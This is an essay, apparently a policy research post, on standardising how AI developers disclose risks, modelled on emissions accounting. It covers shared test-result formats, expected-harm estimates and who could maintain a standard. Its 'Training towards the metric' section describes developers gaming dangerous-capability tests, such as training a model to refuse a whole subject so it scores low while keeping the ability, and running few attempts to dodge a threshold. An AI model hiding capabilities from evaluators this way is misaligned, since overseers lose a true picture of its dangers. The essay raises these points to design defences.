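A bank's report might list AI-enabled fraud as a risk and, next to it, a safeguard such as a second check on all transfers above $10,000. Companies rarely link safeguards to risks this way today, so this would be an improvement. But readers still couldn't tell whether the bank expects to lose $1 million or $100 million a year to such fraud.

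The role tier would barely shorten the list for frontier developers, because the experts in the Delphi study held general-purpose developers highly responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks. The sector tier would need an official list for each industry. The SASB Standards, which the ISSB maintains, already set disclosure topics for 77 industries, but Partnership on AI notes that the standards date from 2018 and have no AI topic.

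Tailored lists partly address an objection from Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the SEC, the American securities regulator. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended AI disclosure guidelines. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), Peirce asked why the rules should "force conformity" when companies use AI so differently. She also worried that prescriptive rules would shape what companies do, an effect no list of topics can entirely avoid.

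### A common format for test results

Developers could also keep their own tests but report the results in a shared format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a format and a public database for the results. It gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge benchmark when testers used different evaluation software.

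In their format, each test run has one record, which contains:

- who ran the test, and whether they work for the developer
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
- the settings, such as the number of attempts
- the scores, whether higher is better, and how uncertain they are
- optionally, a separate file with every question and answer

For a hacking test, a developer might publish that its model completed a simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and that its own staff ran the test. A rival's score of 6 out of 10 would be comparable if it reported the same test conditions. If the rival had allowed ten times as many tokens, readers would see that the scores didn't measure the same thing.

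Published results usually omit such details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which examines 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, finds that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. These omissions can hide large differences. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of the hacking benchmark CyberGym with OpenAI's internal setup, while the best score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%.

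By May 2026, the database of Batzner and colleagues held more than 200,000 results. Contributors can't alter a record once the database has accepted it, so they have to publish corrections, whereas companies often revise their emissions figures without announcing the change.

The format has few compulsory fields so that it can include as many existing results as possible. A disclosure rule would have to make more fields compulsory, since a developer could otherwise comply without reporting the number of attempts. The rule would also have to require results for particular dangers, because developers could use the format and still skip tests they would rather avoid.

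### A single estimate of expected harm

The most ambitious proposal is for developers to publish how much harm they expect a model to cause. The developer in the earlier ransomware example might report that its model adds $50 million a year in damage, with a plausible range of $10 million to $200 million.

Murray and colleagues argue that regulators could compare a risk estimate with a legal threshold, which they can't do with a test score. They note that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. Those industries could base their estimates partly on records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail, but AI developers have no similar records for most steps of an attack.

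An estimate of expected harm could also show how strong a developer's safeguards need to be. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restrictions on access to Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut the added damage from $67.9 billion a year with public access to below $1 billion, or about 1.5% of that level. An auditor could then look for evidence that the developer's vetting and monitoring are that effective.

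Developers are far from working this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google's framework 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it or giving a probability.

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule on cyberattacks that doesn't rely on the dollar estimate. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the full 32-step simulated attack using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. No model from before 2026 had done so. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Only GPT-5.5, which succeeded less often, triggered safeguards under its developer's framework, because OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's didn't. The proposed rule would have covered both models.

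The rule applies when the statistical lower bound on the success rate is above zero, which requires only one success. A developer could therefore avoid the rule by running fewer attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, and a shared standard would have to do the same for every developer.

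*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a different single figure, modelled on the risk weights that banks apply to their loans:

**compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach would have 4 × 10²⁵ operations at risk. This total is easier to calculate than expected harm, but the relative scores make it unreliable over time. If a rival released a system twice as widely used as the previous leader, the model's reach score would fall to 0.25 and its total would halve, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

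### The four designs compared

| Design | What a disclosure rule could refer to today | What is still missing | Closest feature of emissions accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with common metrics | Published formulas for fairness and energy use | An adopted standard, and metrics for misuse and loss of control | The list of gases to count, without the conversion to CO2e |
| Risks by sector and role | MIT's list of 24 risks and the experts' ratings | Official lists for each industry, and any measure of size | The scopes and the 15 categories of Scope 3 |
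| Common format for tests | The Every Eval Ever format, and STREAM for chemical and biological tests | More compulsory fields, and agreement on which dangers to test for | Activity data with an audit trail |
| Expected harm | Published methods for building risk models, and the severity thresholds in state laws | Evidence linking test results to harm | Emission factors and the total in CO2e |

The designs could be combined in a rule that lists the risks a developer has to cover, requires test results in a common format, and keeps any estimate of harm separate. The Protocol's working groups are considering a similar separation between the physical inventory and the estimated impact of a company's actions.

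### Authors who prefer other precedents

Dan Firger, who runs a climate finance advisory firm, writes in ImpactAlpha that the history of climate disclosure offers AI useful lessons despite the lack of a common metric. In his view, the climate Task Force succeeded partly because financial regulators backed it. He warns against mission creep and overlapping initiatives, which he thinks confused investors and fed the political backlash. He advises investors to start with "good enough" definitions and whatever measurement already works, rather than wait for an AI version of the Task Force.

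The AI Disclosures Project prefers the SEC's 2023 rules on cybersecurity as a model. Under this approach, as described in SSRC's *New Policy Note Proposes Framework for AI Governance*, companies would report AI incidents on the form they use for urgent news and discuss AI risks in their annual reports, wherever the information is material. The SEC could introduce these rules soon because they don't require a measure of risk. But the disclosures would leave out most harm to people other than investors, and investors still couldn't compare companies' risks.

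London Business School's *AI governance gap* suggests that a company that deployed AI widely could set aside money for social harms that appear slowly, such as lost jobs, as banks do for the loan losses they expect. Companies might estimate these harms more carefully if their own money depended on the result, though they would also have a reason to underestimate them.

### Fixing a method too early

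Critics of standards worry that a method adopted now will be obsolete before most developers use it, or will commit everyone to a bad choice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave them some support in January 2026, when it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and notes that comparable scales don't require reducing each risk to a single value.

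Wasi and colleagues reply that a standard can combine a stable core, revised every few years, with extensions that change more often. In areas that develop quickly, regulators could let companies depart from the standard if the companies explain why. The Protocol's founders had time to revise their method because its use was almost entirely voluntary for most of two decades.

An early mistake would do more damage in a compulsory estimate of harm than in a common reporting format, so the objection is much stronger against the estimate. If a law required developers to use a wrong conversion from test scores to harm, they could spend years reducing the wrong risks while their reported totals improved. A format that lacks a field is easier to correct, because its maintainers can add one.

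### Training towards the metric

A developer may improve its reported risk figures without making its model safer. Companies have similarly lowered their reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates from dams that would have run anyway.

Wasi and colleagues propose requiring developers to justify their choice of metrics, letting outsiders spot-check systems in use, and withdrawing certificates if the results diverge from the label. They also distinguish integrity from truthfulness, since a digital signature can show that nobody altered a figure after the developer signed it, but not that the developer used a fair test. Independent auditors would have to repeat the test to find out.

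Hidden tests are another defence, because a model can't have memorised the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

Most defences of this kind assume that developers want high scores. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards would prefer a low score. Hidden questions help in this case too, because the developer can't train the model to fail them specifically. But it could still train the model to refuse the whole subject, which would lower the score without removing the ability. Testers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or permission to fine-tune the model themselves.

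### Publishing details that help attackers

A full report on a weapons test could teach readers something about weapons. Saeri and colleagues reply that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. US listed companies already describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report incident details to regulators confidentially.

The same division could apply to test results, because Batzner and colleagues' format separates the scores and settings from the questions and answers. For a biology test, a developer could publish the scores and settings and send the questions and answers to a regulator. A score alone might still tell criminals which model to try, but they can probably find that out by using the models.

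Secrecy makes results harder to check, because only a few approved outsiders could have the data needed to repeat a dangerous test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends sharing enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. In February 2026, the international network of government AI institutes still considered what to share an open question, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

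### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion is much less exact than it looks, because it depends on a very rough estimate of the cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues therefore make strong claims only about whether the harm exceeds $1 billion. A disclosure rule could likewise require a range, or only a statement of whether the estimate is above or below a threshold. London Business School defends rough estimates more generally, on the grounds that most organisations currently make no structured assessment of such harms.

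Ranges don't help with harms that nobody can quantify. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that methods from the insurance industry suit risks with clear monetary costs, but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. If a developer reported dollar damage from fraud and left the entry for biological weapons blank, readers might read the blank as zero. The model whose worst dangers were hardest to estimate could then have the lowest total. A standard would at least have to require developers to mark such a risk "not estimated", much as the Protocol's draft revision separates categories that a company has excluded from those that don't apply to it.

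### Tests that go out of date

The Protocol's 2004 Corporate Standard is still in force, while a hacking benchmark can become too easy within a year or two. But the standard has lasted partly because it leaves emission factors to government agencies and others, who update them as power grids and fuels change.

An AI standard could also keep its rules separate from its test tasks, which become outdated. The rules would cover matters such as how many attempts to allow, how to count refusals and how to report uncertainty. A maintainer would replace the tasks when models began to solve nearly all of them. Anterola and colleagues already exclude the benchmark Cybench for this reason.

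Each replacement interrupts comparisons over time unless testers run an old model on the new test. Suppose last year's model scored 90% on the old test, but on the new test it scores 30% and this year's model scores 45%. Readers can see a 15-point improvement that the old test had almost no room to show. Developers would therefore have to keep old models available to testers after withdrawing them from sale.

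### Who could write and maintain the method

**Government institutes** have published the most on how to run tests. Their international network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, according to AISI. In February 2026 the network announced that it had agreed on principles of reproducibility and transparency, and in July it published NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests of language models. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes automated tests as repeatable and needing no direct human judgement to score each item, a definition that excludes expert red-teaming and most human uplift trials.

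NIST has also published a report on analysing benchmark results, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August 2026 draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". These tests should suit each organisation better, but their results will be harder to compare.

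The institutes can test some models before release, and they don't sell models themselves. But a new government can change their priorities, as happened with the SEC's climate rule. A method owned by the whole network would be less exposed to such changes than one owned by a single country.

**ISO and the European standards bodies** have the clearest route into law. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and a specification for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things, but no method for estimating catastrophic risk. The European bodies have concentrated on high-risk applications such as hiring software. Wasi and colleagues would give responsibility for the shared measure to ISO, the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. Formal standards take years, so these bodies are better suited to maintaining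 the stable rules than to replacing the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the most direct access to what developers know. It has published reports on assessing dangerous capabilities and a preliminary taxonomy of biological safety tests. These publications describe and compare practices but don't commit members to the same tests or pass marks. If the Forum set a shared measure, its members would also be writing the rules for judging their own products.

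MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, already runs a shared safety test. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, gives chatbots prompts from 12 categories of hazard, keeps some of the prompts secret, and grades the systems on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. But the benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, which is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

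**A new multi-party body** could copy the partnership between WRI and WBCSD, which made the Protocol credible to both environmental groups and business. It would need developers for their technical knowledge, and independent researchers and civil society groups to keep the developers from choosing convenient methods. The community behind Every Eval Ever works this way on a small scale. About 150 people from research, industry and governance gave feedback on its format, and a group of core maintainers has the final say in disputes.

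Whoever maintains the method wouldn't need the power to enforce it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has no enforcement powers, and regulators whose rules refer to it do the enforcing. Anterola and colleagues write that outsiders could already check part of their proposed rule on cyberattacks, but that no existing body can enforce a shared minimum across companies. SB 53, for instance, penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks rather than a shared minimum. Anterola and colleagues see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible ways to make the minimum binding.
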